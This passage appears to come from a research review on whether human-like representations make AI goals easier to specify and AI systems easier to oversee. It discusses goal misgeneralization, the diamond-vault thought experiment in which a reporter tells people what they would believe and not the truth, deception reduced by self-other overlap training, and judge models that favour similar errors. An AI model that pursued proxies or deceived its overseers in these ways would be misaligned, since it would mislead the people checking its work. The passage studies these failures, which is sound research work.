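Wynn and colleagues ran this comparison with the real ratings. "Bad choices" are actions that score below 50, out of 1,000 choices.

| Similarities based on | Score to learn | Average score while learning | Bad choices while learning | Average score on new actions | Bad choices on new actions |
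| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human ratings | Morality | 80.0 | 38 | 71.3 | 18 |
| Length | Morality | 44.1 | 594 | 51.6 | 438 |
| Human ratings | Length | 70.2 | 72 | 48.3 | 476 |
| Length | Length | 80.4 | 31 | 44.3 | 531 |

Human similarities are much better than length for learning morality, but length is a very weak baseline because it doesn't depend on what the actions are. A fairer comparison uses similarities from 20 language models, whose correlations with the human ratings ranged from 0.06 to 0.40. More human-like similarities led to higher morality scores on new actions (a rank correlation of 0.63). The same was true for all of the other nine qualities except how difficult an action is.

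The results on safety during learning are less clear. For morality, compassion, integrity and loyalty, agents with more human-like similarities made slightly more bad choices while learning. Wynn and colleagues explain that these were mostly actions that scored just below the cutoff of 50, and that the same agents made far fewer severely bad choices.

The more human-like language models also tend to be better models in general, with GPT-4 at the top and Doc2Vec, an old method, near the bottom. To vary human-likeness more directly, Wynn and colleagues gradually blended each model's similarities with the human ones, and performance improved for every model. A useful control would blend in another good model's similarities instead. People may also rate two actions as similar partly because both seem wrong, in which case the similarities already contain some of the moral information the agent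 is supposed to learn.

These experiments measure how well an agent that has been told about a value applies it to new actions, which matters for AI systems that learn from limited feedback. But because the reward is the human score itself, and no specific alternative goal fits the training data equally well, a low score on those actions shows that the agent guessed badly, not that it adopted another goal.

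When Wynn and colleagues had nine language models choose the actions themselves, nearly all their choices were good, and the correlation between human-likeness and reward was only 0.1. The task was too easy to be much of a test for models already trained to follow human preferences.

In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) study how training a language model on one value affects its other values. They took 66 values from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, trained separate copies of four other models on one value each, and tested the copies on scenarios in which two values conflict. They measure an increase as the share of the gap to 100% that training closes. For example, if training on fairness raises the share of relevant scenarios in which a model acts honestly from 40% to 70%, the effect of fairness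 on honesty is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5.

Liu and colleagues found that the similarity between a model's internal representations of two values predicted how much training on one would affect the other (correlation 0.45). The similarity of the values' written descriptions barely predicted it (0.05). The study did not train models on human similarity judgments or compare them with people, so the result bears only indirectly on human-like representations. A worthwhile next experiment would be to train a model to group values as people do and test whether later training on one value spreads differently to others.

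### Human-like preferences among solutions

In *Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases*, Kumar, Correa and colleagues (2022) gave reinforcement learning agents a more human-like inductive bias. The agents played a game on a four-by-four board, uncovering tiles one at a time to find all the red ones while uncovering as few white ones as possible. An agent that knows what patterns to expect can uncover fewer white tiles.

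To get patterns that people find natural, the researchers covered one tile of a board and asked a participant what colour it should be if a very simple rule had produced the board. They filled in the answer, covered a different tile and passed the board to another participant, and so on, keeping the 500 most common boards. For contrast, they trained a small network to predict covered tiles on these boards with over 99% accuracy, then used it to generate new boards by the same procedure. The machine-made boards had similar statistics but lacked the simple shapes that people favour.

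People did better on the human boards, but an ordinary agent did better on the machine-made ones, even though it had trained only on human boards. Kumar and colleagues then added a loss that trained the agent to predict a second representation of the hidden board while it played.

The table shows how the choice of representation affected the agents. The programs are instructions for drawing a board, and other software found them automatically. In one version, that software could also save and reuse useful sequences of commands.

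| What the agent also predicted | Boards it did better on | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | Machine-made | < 0.0001 |
| The board itself | No significant difference | 0.25 |
| A list of the red tiles' positions in words | Machine-made | 0.0016 |
| People's descriptions of the board | Human | < 0.0001 |
| Programs made of basic commands | No significant difference | 0.11 |
| Programs with reusable sequences | Human | < 0.0001 |

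The experiments were well controlled. Training the agent to predict the board itself gave it complete information about the tiles but didn't produce the human pattern of performance. Training it to predict people's descriptions did, and also made it worse on the machine-made boards, so the descriptions didn't simply improve its performance overall. Programs with reusable sequences also produced the human pattern, without any human descriptions. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the important ingredient is abstraction, such as describing several tiles as a "U shape". Designers may not need to collect descriptions from people if software can generate abstract ones.

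This is direct evidence that an added loss can give an agent more human-like expectations. It doesn't show whether the loss changes the goal an agent learns, because every agent was rewarded for finding red tiles and no test put that goal in conflict with another.

Experiments with human gaze bear more directly on the problem of acting for the wrong reason. In imitation learning, an agent copies an expert's actions, but it may rely on something that merely accompanies those actions, a problem called causal confusion. For example, if recordings from inside a car show a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes, an agent could learn to brake when the light is on instead of when the traffic light is red.

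In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) recorded the eye movements of people playing 15 Atari games for a total of 1,160 minutes. Their loss adds the squared difference between a map of the agent's internal activity and a map of where the player looked shortly before, during and after each moment. The agent needs no gaze data after training.

They tested each method on the normal games and on a confounded version, in which an indicator in the training images showed the player's previous action. Since players often repeat an action, an agent can imitate them fairly well by copying the indicator. OREO, one of the methods compared, hides randomly chosen objects during training and does not use gaze. The last row of the table shows how much lower each method scored in the confounded version, averaged over the 15 games.

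| | Ordinary imitation | With gaze (GABRIL) | OREO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average gain over ordinary imitation, normal games | – | 13.0% | 13.0% |
| Average gain over ordinary imitation, confounded games | – | 27.1% | 11.3% |
| Share of score lost to the confound | 30% | 22% | 31% |

Gaze reduced the damage from the indicator in 13 of the 15 games, but it removed only about a quarter of the damage on average. OREO helped as much as gaze in the normal games but did not make agents any less vulnerable to the indicator. Gaze therefore seems to reduce causal confusion specifically, in addition to improving performance generally. A control with shuffled gaze would strengthen this conclusion, because any map that gives little weight to the indicator's part of the screen might help.

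Banayeeanzade and colleagues also prove that an agent would be immune to the confound if the expert's gaze didn't depend on it and the agent's whole internal representation could be recovered from the gaze map. They acknowledge that neither condition holds in practice, since even experts get distracted and a useful agent has to represent more than where to look.

In a driving simulator, gaze improved performance by 8.2% on familiar routes and 8.5% on unfamiliar ones. These results come from one trained model per method.

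All of these results are scores, so they measure performance under changed conditions rather than what the agents were trying to do. Researchers could measure the confusion directly by making the indicator show a random action at test time and counting how often the agent copies it.

### Tests that separate the possible goals

*Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (Lampinen, Roy and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to a real test of the learned goal. In training, an agent earned a reward for choosing the one object that differed from the others in colour, shape and texture, so any of the three features could define the goal. In the test, one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture, so the agent's choice showed which feature it had learned to pursue.

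Agents trained on reward alone mostly chose by colour. Other agents also learned to predict short explanations that mentioned only one feature, and more than 85% of their test choices followed that feature. The reward was the same in every condition, so an added prediction task can change which goal an agent learns.

However, a program generated the explanations, and those given to each agent consistently named one feature. This is more like telling the agent which goal to adopt than giving it human-like perception in general. Human similarity judgments would reflect colour, shape and texture to varying degrees, and nobody would have chosen them with this goal in mind.

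Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that ordinary agents playing the game Pong can learn to follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball, because the opponent always follows the ball. When the researchers hid the opponent, these agents failed even to catch the ball, although maps of what influenced their actions had looked sensible. The researchers also built agents that choose actions using concepts people understand, such as the distance between two objects. They corrected the problem by having a person remove the opponent's position from the concepts the agents could use.

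Understandable concepts made that correction easy, but the person still had to know which concept to remove. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) reports a similar result. Agents given a list of objects instead of raw pixels handled colour changes well but still failed on most gameplay changes, including ones that made the game easier for people.

Human-like perception might help more in CoinRun. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) found signs that an agent trained there doesn't represent the coin at all. An agent can't pursue a coin it doesn't represent, so a loss that made it represent the coin would remove at least one obstacle. Nobody seems to have published a test of such a loss, based on human data, in CoinRun or on any other benchmark for goal misgeneralization.

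*Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024) trains models to have similar internal activity when they process information about themselves and about others. It reports that this training reduced deceptive behaviour by an amount that varied between scenarios. In one experiment, the reward still favoured deception during the training. This is a borderline case because the method uses no human data, but the results are another reason to think that constraints on representations can affect what a system does.

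### The missing experiment

A good test would compare agents that earn the same reward in training but represent the game differently. In CoinRun, researchers could first collect people's odd-one-out judgments about game images in which the coin, end wall, monsters and background vary independently. They would then train three groups of agents on ordinary levels, where the coin is always at the end wall. The first group would have an alignment loss based on the human judgments, the second would have the same loss with labels from a non-human teacher for the same images, and the third would have no added loss. The alignment loss should apply throughout training, because the reward alone does little to keep an agent representing the coin separately from the wall.

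The test levels should put the coin and the end wall in opposite directions, so that no agent picks up the coin on its way to the wall. For each agent, the researchers would count how often it reaches the coin first, the wall first or neither. The count for neither shows whether the agent is still competent.

If the agents reached the coin first in 10% of levels with no added loss, 25% with the non-human teacher and 45% with human judgments, then 20 of the 35 percentage points gained would depend on the human data. Identically trained agents can behave quite differently, so the number of agents matters more than the number of levels. If the standard deviation between agents is 20 points, 20 agents per group would give a standard error of about 6 points for the difference between two groups, which is small enough to detect a 20-point gain.

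Even that result would need careful interpretation, because the training levels are the same whether the designers want the agent to get the coin or to reach the wall. An agent that always prefers coins is right in one case and wrong in the other. Human-like perception can make agents more likely to learn the intended goal only if designers usually intend goals that seem natural to people. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment in many games with the same human-aligned network. They would show people only the training levels, ask them what the goal is, and check whether the aligned agents learn that goal more often than the controls do.

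## Whether shared concepts make a goal easier to specify

Until someone runs that experiment, the case for human-like representations as a safety measure depends mostly on the argument that a network will learn a designer's goal more easily if it already has the concepts the designer uses to think about that goal.

### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Its predictor takes a possible sequence of actions and predicts what a camera will show. People judge which predicted videos look good, another model learns to imitate their judgments, and the system carries out the sequence whose video that model rates highest. Many sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so they can judge only the video. If a sequence ends with a thief swapping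 the diamond for a perfect fake, the video still looks fine and the system may choose it.

To predict that video correctly, the predictor presumably has to represent the swap. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, an output head that uses the predictor's internal activity to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They would train it on simple cases where people can be sure of the answer. Two very different reporters would get all of these cases right:

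- A direct translator finds what in the predictor's activity corresponds to the diamond's location, and answers from that.
- A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and gives that as its answer.

The two give different answers only when the video would fool a person, and the training cases exclude such videos. If people do mislabel a few cases, training favours the simulator, because it copies their mistakes.

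The translator may be hard to find because the predictor may not divide up the world the way people do. A person might think of the diamond as in the vault, in a thief's bag or out of the country, while the predictor stores what is at every point in space. That translation is simple, because one can search the points for the diamond. Christiano and colleagues worry more about cases where part of a network's computation matches no concept a person would recognize. Finding how the network's concepts correspond to a person's is called ontology identification. They studied it in a simplified case, where the AI's model of the world is a web of events linked by probabilities, and were unsure whether it made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty of getting honest answers.

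### Why shared concepts should help

Alignment training would make the correspondence simpler by changing the model itself. The argument has four steps:

1. Designers state a goal in human terms, such as keeping the diamond in the vault.
2. The system has to compute this goal from its representations. If one feature tracks the diamond's location, the computation is short. If the information is scattered over thousands of features, it is long.
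3. Among solutions that fit the training data, training tends to find simple ones, such as those with small weights.
4. A goal with a short counterpart inside the model is therefore more likely to win against a substitute, such as making the camera show a diamond.

The third step could work as follows. Suppose a network should output 1 when the diamond is safe, and it has one feature for the diamond and another for the camera picture. The two always agree in training, but the camera feature has size 3 and the diamond feature has size 1. The weights must satisfy 3w_camera + w_diamond = 1, and the sum of their squares is smallest when w_camera is 0.3 and w_diamond is 0.1. If the diamond is missing but the camera picture is perfectly faked, the output is still 0.9. If alignment training reversed the two sizes, the output would be only 0.1.

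Christiano and colleagues consider a similar argument about reporters. A human simulator must contain a whole model of how people interpret what they see, while a translator needs only the concepts in the question, so a penalty on complexity should favour the translator. Their counterexample is a predictor so large and unfamiliar that the translator becomes longer than the human simulator. The invented lengths below, in bits, show how human-like concepts could make the translator shorter again.

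| Predictor | Translator | Simulator | Shorter reporter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small | 100 | 1,000 | Translator |
| Very large | 5,000 | 1,000 | Simulator |
| Very large, with human-like concepts | 50 | 1,000 | Translator |

Some evidence suggests that human-like concepts are easier to find inside a model. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) reports that people could interpret a vision model's features more easily if the model more closely matched human similarity judgments about broad categories. Agreement with people about where to look was not significantly linked to interpretability, but the published p-values imply that this comparison covered only about six models. The finding concerns how easily people can find a concept, which is not quite the same as how easily a model learns a goal in training.

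### Concepts before values

*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) argues that an AI system can misread what people want if it doesn't know which concepts they are using. For example, someone standing in a bike lane may seem to want to be hit by a bicycle, unless the observer considers that the person may not have noticed the lane.

In the main example, Alice wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through an unlocked building. If she doesn't realize the building is unlocked, she goes to the restaurant, and an observer who assumes she knows will conclude that she prefers the restaurant.

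The usual method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers the reward R that best explains a person's path ζ, assuming that the person plans with the true map. Rane and colleagues infer the reward together with the map T̃ that the person has in mind:

P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃)

Suppose that 95% of the time, Alice takes the best option she believes is open. An observer sees her go to the restaurant twice when the bakery is in the courtyard, and to the bakery once when it is on the street. Starting from even odds, the usual method gives a 5% chance that she prefers the bakery. Allowing a 50% chance that she doesn't know about unlocked buildings raises that chance to about 90%.

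Rane and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated mazes. In the case like Alice's, the usual method inferred the wrong preference with high confidence, while the joint method inferred the right one. When 100 people judged the same paths, 70% inferred the preference correctly in this case, compared with 98% or 99% in three easier ones. People's answers correlated at 0.97 with the joint method's and 0.76 with the usual method's, though over only four cases.

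This is good evidence that a system needs to know which concepts people use, but not that it should adopt them. A robot that copied Alice's map would infer her preference correctly and then fail to reach the bakery, because it wouldn't know about the unlocked building either. It needs both maps, and an alignment loss that pulls the network toward hers could erase the better one. Rane and colleagues also told the joint method which feature people might overlook, and they acknowledge that real situations have countless such features. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) argues more generally that people and AI systems need to share concepts before anyone can try to align their values.

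### Cases that people can't judge

A network can learn from human judgments only the distinctions that people make. Someone who sees a real diamond and a perfect fake will rate the two scenes as identical, so an alignment loss would train the network to ignore the difference that the vault's owner cares about.

The best reply is that people don't have to judge from the video alone. If they were told that one diamond is a fake, they would rate the scenes as very different. Christiano and colleagues suggest getting such labels by having one person operate the vault, try to fool the others and then report what really happened. If the camera software has 100 weaknesses and an observer thinks of only three, the observer will miss an attack that exploits one of the others, but the operator's label will be right. AI assistants could extend this by teaching people about attacks they would never have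 thought of.

More data can therefore answer part of this objection, up to the limit of what people can come to understand. Christiano and colleagues think that limit could matter, because a network might learn some facts through ordinary training with far less computation than explaining them to people would take. A commenter on the LessWrong post *implications of automated ontology identification* points out that two possible worlds can match on every labelled case and differ on a new one, so labels alone can't guarantee the right answer in both. Designers have to hope that a network that separates real diamonds from fakes in cases people can understand will also do so in cases they can't.

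### A separate part that predicts people

A network could also satisfy the alignment loss by adding features that predict human judgments, while its objective still depends on other features. The similarity score can then rise to nearly 1 while the network's answers stay the same.

For the vault, this would be worse than no alignment training. If the network already contains a predictor of human beliefs, a human simulator only has to read out that predictor's output. In the invented example, the simulator's length might fall from 1,000 bits to 10 while the translator's stayed at 5,000, so a penalty on complexity would favour the simulator, which is the wrong reporter, even more strongly.

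One can reply that keeping two sets of concepts uses capacity, and that designers can make it harder. They could apply the alignment loss to a narrow layer and let the objective use only what passes through that layer. They could also change the diamond feature directly and check whether the system's actions change. These measures would make the problem less likely, but a narrow layer can still carry the camera feature so weakly that it barely affects similarity scores.

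More similarity judgments of the same kind won't answer this objection, because a model that predicts people well will fit those too. Data from cases where human belief differs from the truth, such as the operator's labels, would help more.

Christiano and colleagues also looked for penalties that need no new labels. One idea is to penalize a reporter for using results that the predictor computes late, because a human simulator needs the predicted video, which is computed last. In their counterexample, a thief first rigs the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether the thief will take it is still uncertain. A reporter could therefore learn to avoid the penalty by using early results to predict what people will believe.

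### Having a concept without pursuing it

A guard and a thief can have the same concept of a diamond in a vault but want opposite things. Christiano and colleagues point out that an agent might care about something simple in its model, such as what the cameras show. People might then be unable to tell whether the agent's plans were dangerous, even if they had the entire model.

Shared concepts could help because an agent can't pursue something that it doesn't represent, which may be why the CoinRun agent didn't pursue the coin. They would also help designers write the goal down themselves, whatever effect the concepts have on the goals that training finds by itself. If designers can locate the diamond feature, they can build the objective from it, or reject any plan after which the feature indicates that the diamond is gone. Christiano and colleagues argue that honest answers to plain factual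 questions like this may be enough to define an acceptable goal even for a very powerful system. However, a system searching for plans that score well on the feature will also find any that score well even though the diamond is gone.

Data about the goal, such as levels where the coin is away from the wall, can answer this objection. No number of similarity judgments would be enough, because they contain no information about which of two things to pursue.

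### Whether capable models converge anyway

Training on human data would be unnecessary if capable networks arrived at human concepts without it. The alignment researcher John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis gives a reason to expect that they would. The exact positions of the molecules in a box of gas hardly affect anything far away, except through a few summaries such as temperature and pressure. Wentworth proposes that most of the world is like this, that a wide range of learning systems will come to use the same summaries, and that many everyday human concepts are summaries of this kind. If he is right, almost any capable model should have a short counterpart to the concept "diamond".

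In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make the related claim that networks trained on different data and tasks are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, with pictures and text as shadows of the same world. Their main measure compares two models by the share of each item's k nearest neighbours that the models have in common. For example, a picture scores 0.4 if four of its ten nearest neighbours are the same in both.

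Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks had more similar representations. Language models that predicted text better also matched vision models more closely in which Wikipedia picture-caption pairs they represented as similar. Huh and colleagues suggest that this happens because fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, and because larger models are more likely to be able to express the best one. They note that this similarity is limited because different senses carry different information. For instance, touch conveys shape but not colour.

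Several papers from 2026 dispute how much models' representations converge. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that larger models can score higher on similarity by chance. Scores such as CKA rise with the number of features, and researchers often report the best match over all pairs of layers, so deeper models have more chances at a high score. Two 12-layer models offer 144 pairs, and two 48-layer models offer 2,304. To correct for this, they shuffle which picture goes with which caption, recompute the score many times, and use the results to set a threshold. Only the part of the real score above that threshold counts, rescaled so that a perfect score is still 1. If the threshold is 0.4, a raw score of 0.5 becomes (0.5 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4), or about 0.17. After this correction, the trend toward global similarity largely disappeared. The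 models' representations still matched in which items were neighbours, but not in the distances between them.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that correcting the maximum over layers can itself remove the global trend, so the question remains open. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) finds that agreement extends beyond local neighbourhoods to the links that join a whole dataset together, but weakens as the test requires distances to match more closely. These results are fairly encouraging for specifying goals, since whether two scenes count as the same kind of thing probably matters more than the exact distance between them.

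Convergence may also depend more on the training method than on model size. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, LeCun (2026) studies models that learn by predicting the representation of one view of a scene from another. He proves that such models, trained separately on different kinds of data, learn the same representation up to a rotation if both views in each training pair show the same scene. A text model of this type with 109 million parameters matched the representations of vision models more closely than any language model tested, the largest of which had 72 billion. Designers who want shared concepts could therefore change how they pair their data, without collecting human judgments.

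Agreement between models doesn't establish what their features represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises what philosophers call the disjunction problem. If a feature is active for both real diamonds and perfect fakes, it might represent "diamond" or "diamond or perfect fake", and comparing similarity structures can't show which. Two models could therefore agree completely while both use a concept that includes fakes, which would be the wrong concept for the vault.

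### How far networks and people agree

Convergence among models helps designers only if the models' representations also converge with people's. People do seem to share a common pattern that models could converge on. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) finds that different people's fMRI representations of what they see are approximately the same up to a rotation.

Mineault accepts convergence as the default but lists four gaps between networks and visual cortex. One is in prediction, where networks account for only about half of the variance in the responses of neurons in inferior temporal cortex, and their scores have changed little in ten years. He also cites work in which networks' agreement with human behaviour kept improving with more data after their agreement with neurons had levelled off. The behavioural trend is probably more relevant to specifying goals.

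Networks also predict neurons better than neurons predict networks, an imbalance called the geometry gap. InternetUA's *ШІ виявився не таким схожим на людський мозок, як вважали вчені* (2026) reports that this imbalance did not appear when researchers compared brains with each other. Mineault suggests that the network features that brains lack may be brittle ones that don't generalize, which would fit the finding that brains predict adversarially trained networks better. An objective could come to depend on such features even in a network that has every human concept.

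*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* separates what models share from what is specific to each. The researchers described each of 162 vision models by 50 dimensions, using 22,248 pictures of objects. They matched every dimension with its closest counterpart in each of the other models and averaged the squared cosine similarities, correcting for chance. These universality scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54, while agreement between separate runs on the same model was typically about 0.84.

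The more widely shared dimensions were easier for people to understand. Raters found no clear meaning in 78% of the least universal dimensions but in only 4% of the most universal ones, which mostly stood for concepts such as animals or food. Models with more universal dimensions also predicted human odd-one-out choices better (a correlation of 0.76). These results support the idea that models and people converge on some of the same concepts.

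Other results from the study support it less. Universality had almost no correlation with a model's size (0.08) or its accuracy on ImageNet (−0.04), so larger or more accurate models may not share more concepts. Model-specific dimensions also contributed as much as universal ones to each model's similarity structure. A network can therefore have a recognizable "animal" dimension and still organize its inputs largely in ways that neither people nor other models share.

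Further training on human similarity judgments raised universality in eight of the nine models tested. This training seems to strengthen concepts that models already partly share. AligNet's results fit this, since the models that had learned from captions needed only a linear map to get nearly all of the benefit. A light adjustment may therefore be enough for everyday objects. The 162 models were compared on pictures of such objects, so their agreement doesn't show that models also share concepts like tampering, which a system guarding the diamond would need.

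## Whether human-like failures help or mislead overseers

A network that shares people's concepts will still make mistakes, and some of them may be ones people would make too. This could make the network easier to supervise, because people have some idea of where they go wrong. It could also make supervision less effective, because a person checking the network's work will tend to miss errors they would have made themselves.

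### Error consistency

Two systems can both be 80% accurate and fail on completely different pictures. To compare the mistakes of networks and people, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a measure called error consistency:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp), with c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Here c_obs is the share of items that both systems get right or both get wrong, c_exp is the agreement expected by chance, and p₁ and p₂ are the two systems' accuracies. A κ of 0 means the systems share no more errors than chance predicts, and a κ of 1 means they fail on exactly the same items.

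Suppose a person and a network each get 80 of 100 pictures right. If their errors were independent, they would be expected to agree on 68 pictures, with both right on 64 and both wrong on 4. If they are instead both right on 72 and both wrong on 12, they agree on 84, and κ is (84 − 68)/(100 − 68) = 0.5. The person then shares 12 of the network's 20 errors, compared with the 4 expected by chance. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that when two accuracies are equal, κ is the share of responses that one system would have to copy from the other to produce this much agreement.

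Two systems that use the same strategy must make similar errors, but systems that use different strategies can make similar errors too. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) points out that κ also ignores what the wrong answers are. If a network calls a fox a dog and a person calls it a cat, κ counts this as agreement, although the person would notice that something was wrong.

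### How human-like current errors are

The first results showed almost no resemblance between human and network errors. On pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, Geirhos and colleagues found a κ of 0.331 between people, but only 0.068 between people and ResNet-50. CORnet-S, the brain-inspired network that Lu and colleagues later trained on EEG, did no better (0.066). The two networks had a κ of 0.711 with each other.

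*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 52 models with 90 people on 17 kinds of altered pictures. On five kinds, including sketches and silhouettes, more accurate models made more human-like errors, and models trained on very large datasets came closest to people. On the other 12 kinds, the gap between model and human errors remained large, and greater accuracy didn't reduce it.

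The latest figures are much higher for some models. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) tested 45 models on 80 silhouettes that ten people had also classified. The table shows a selection.

| | Accuracy | Error consistency with people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 71.9% | 0.489 |
| SigLIP | 83.8% | 0.365 |
| CLIP | 75.0% | 0.453 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.1% | 0.478 |
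| GPT-5.5 | 76.2% | 0.510 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5% | 0.589 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.8% | 0.389 |

Of the 45 models, 34 were more accurate than people, but only four were as consistent with people as people are with each other. The figures for single models are uncertain because they are based on only 80 pictures. Klein and colleagues calculate that a comparison of two observers can have a 95% confidence interval about 0.2 wide even with 400 trials. They also found that many published differences between vision models are not statistically significant.

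People in these experiments also saw each picture for only a fifth of a second. Someone reviewing an AI system's work has more time and will make different mistakes. In the available evidence, models' errors resemble human errors less on slower tasks. *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models* (2025) reports that on six chart-reading tests, every model's pattern of errors was far less human-like than the noise ceiling allowed.

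A network's errors can become more human-like without any change to the network. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) blurred the test images they gave to a CLIP model. Its error consistency rose from 0.28 to 0.37, compared with 0.43 for people, while its accuracy fell from 78% to 72%. The blurred images roughly match what the eye passes to the brain in a brief glance. The network became more human-like because it lost information that people also lacked, which seems undesirable in a system meant to help them.

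### The case that familiar failures help

Suppose an AI system is wrong on 100 of 1,000 pictures, and a person has time to check 100. If the system fails on exactly the 100 blurred pictures, the person can find every error by checking those. If the errors are scattered at random, the person will find about ten.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, ran controlled experiments in which people decided whether to accept or override an AI's recommendation. To do this well, people need a mental model of when the AI errs. The researchers varied how simple the AI's failure conditions were to describe, and whether it always failed under those conditions or only sometimes. People more easily learned when to trust the AI if its failures were simple to describe and consistent.

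This is good evidence that predictable failures help overseers, though failures can be predictable without being human-like. A calculator that fails on every number with more than ten digits is predictable, but people don't fail that way. Human-likeness is useful when failures are too complicated to describe, because overseers can predict them by asking themselves whether a case is hard. Athreya and Malladi report the correlation between how many people recognized a silhouette and whether a model did. It was 0.81 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.53 for SigLIP, so human difficulty accounts for about 66% of the variation in Claude's successes and 28% in SigLIP's.

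An update can make a user's knowledge of when to trust an AI out of date. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) describes a user's trust as a function that predicts whether the AI will get each input right. A more accurate version can still fail on inputs where the user has learned to trust the AI. Claude Opus 4.8 was slightly more accurate on silhouettes than Opus 4.6, but its errors were much less like people's.

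People also supervise AI systems by correcting them, and a correction works only if the system generalizes from it as the person intended. *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Teaching* (Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues, 2024) tested the reverse situation, in which computer programs taught 480 people to label the cells of a grid. The program revealed one labelled example from each category, and the person labelled the rest. Some grids were blank and others showed stick-figure dinosaurs arranged by their features. The program chose its examples using its own copy of the grid, in which the researchers had swapped some items, so an example from the middle of a category on the program's grid could be at the edge on the person's. The study had 24 conditions (six levels of swapping, two kinds of grid and two category layouts), with 20 people in each.

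People generally did better when the two grids were more alike. The researchers later estimated that a program with no errors and an alignment of 0.3 would teach about as well as one with a 40% error rate and an alignment of 0.8. The experiment didn't test the effect of errors directly, because all the programs in it had perfect labels. The benefit of alignment was less clear when each category was a column of the grid (for blank grids, the correlation was 0.59, with p = 0.22), probably because people don't expect categories to be arranged that way.

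### The case that they mislead

When two judges make different mistakes, each can catch some of the other's. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, measured this benefit on 4,800 noisy pictures labelled by both people and image classifiers. Their statistical model combined two judges' answers, taking into account each judge's confidence, and estimated how strongly the judges' underlying confidence was correlated. The correlation was about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two classifiers, but only about 0.4 between a person and a classifier. A person paired with a classifier often did better than two people or two classifiers.

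Combining two equally good judges multiplies the signal strength of one judge by √(2/(1 + ρ)), where ρ is the correlation between their errors. The combined signal is 20% stronger than one judge's when ρ = 0.4 and 8% stronger when ρ = 0.7. A classifier that resembled people as closely as they resemble each other would therefore lose more than half of its value as a second opinion.

As an exception, a high correlation between the two judges' errors can help when one judge is much better than the other. This is because an ideal combination of their judgments uses the weaker judge to estimate the noise they share and subtracts it, which a human reviewer is unlikely to manage.

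Goel and colleagues tested how shared errors affect language models' supervision of each other. Nine models judged the written answers of 39 models without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. This was partly because the similar models were often more accurate, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after controlling for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the two models were actually 41% and 51% accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions.

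They also trained strong models on labels from weaker ones, a common stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, the strong model gained less when its mistakes were already similar to its supervisor's. The teaching experiment, which seems to conflict with this result, measured a different kind of similarity. A student needs to share the teacher's concepts to interpret examples as the teacher meant them, but can learn something new only if the teacher knows things the student doesn't. Oversight would work best if the supervisor and the model shared concepts but made different mistakes. An alignment loss can't be relied on to produce this combination, because it also copies biases that people share.

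When Goel and colleagues compared 130 language models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. If this trend continues, an AI checker that replaces a human one may not be very independent of the model it checks. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that their results are correlations. Showing causation would require making a model less similar to others without making it less capable. The models are also old now, and none of the judges were human, though a person judging a human-like system would presumably favour familiar mistakes too.

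People may also trust a system in areas where nobody has tested it because it behaves in familiar ways. This kind of inference is often reasonable for people, since someone who can do calculus can almost certainly add, but it is much less safe for AI systems. Athreya and Malladi gave their models four tasks and found that how human-like a model was on one task was a poor predictor of how human-like it was on the others (rank correlations of 0.15 to 0.62). Claude Opus 4.6 had the most human-like errors on silhouettes, but when it had to choose the odd one out of three objects, it agreed with people 40.4% of the time, barely more than the 39% it would have scored by always choosing the same position.

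This shows that such trust would often be mistaken, but not how readily people give it. To measure that, an experiment would have to compare how much people rely on two equally accurate systems, one more human-like than the other.

### Counting the errors that get through

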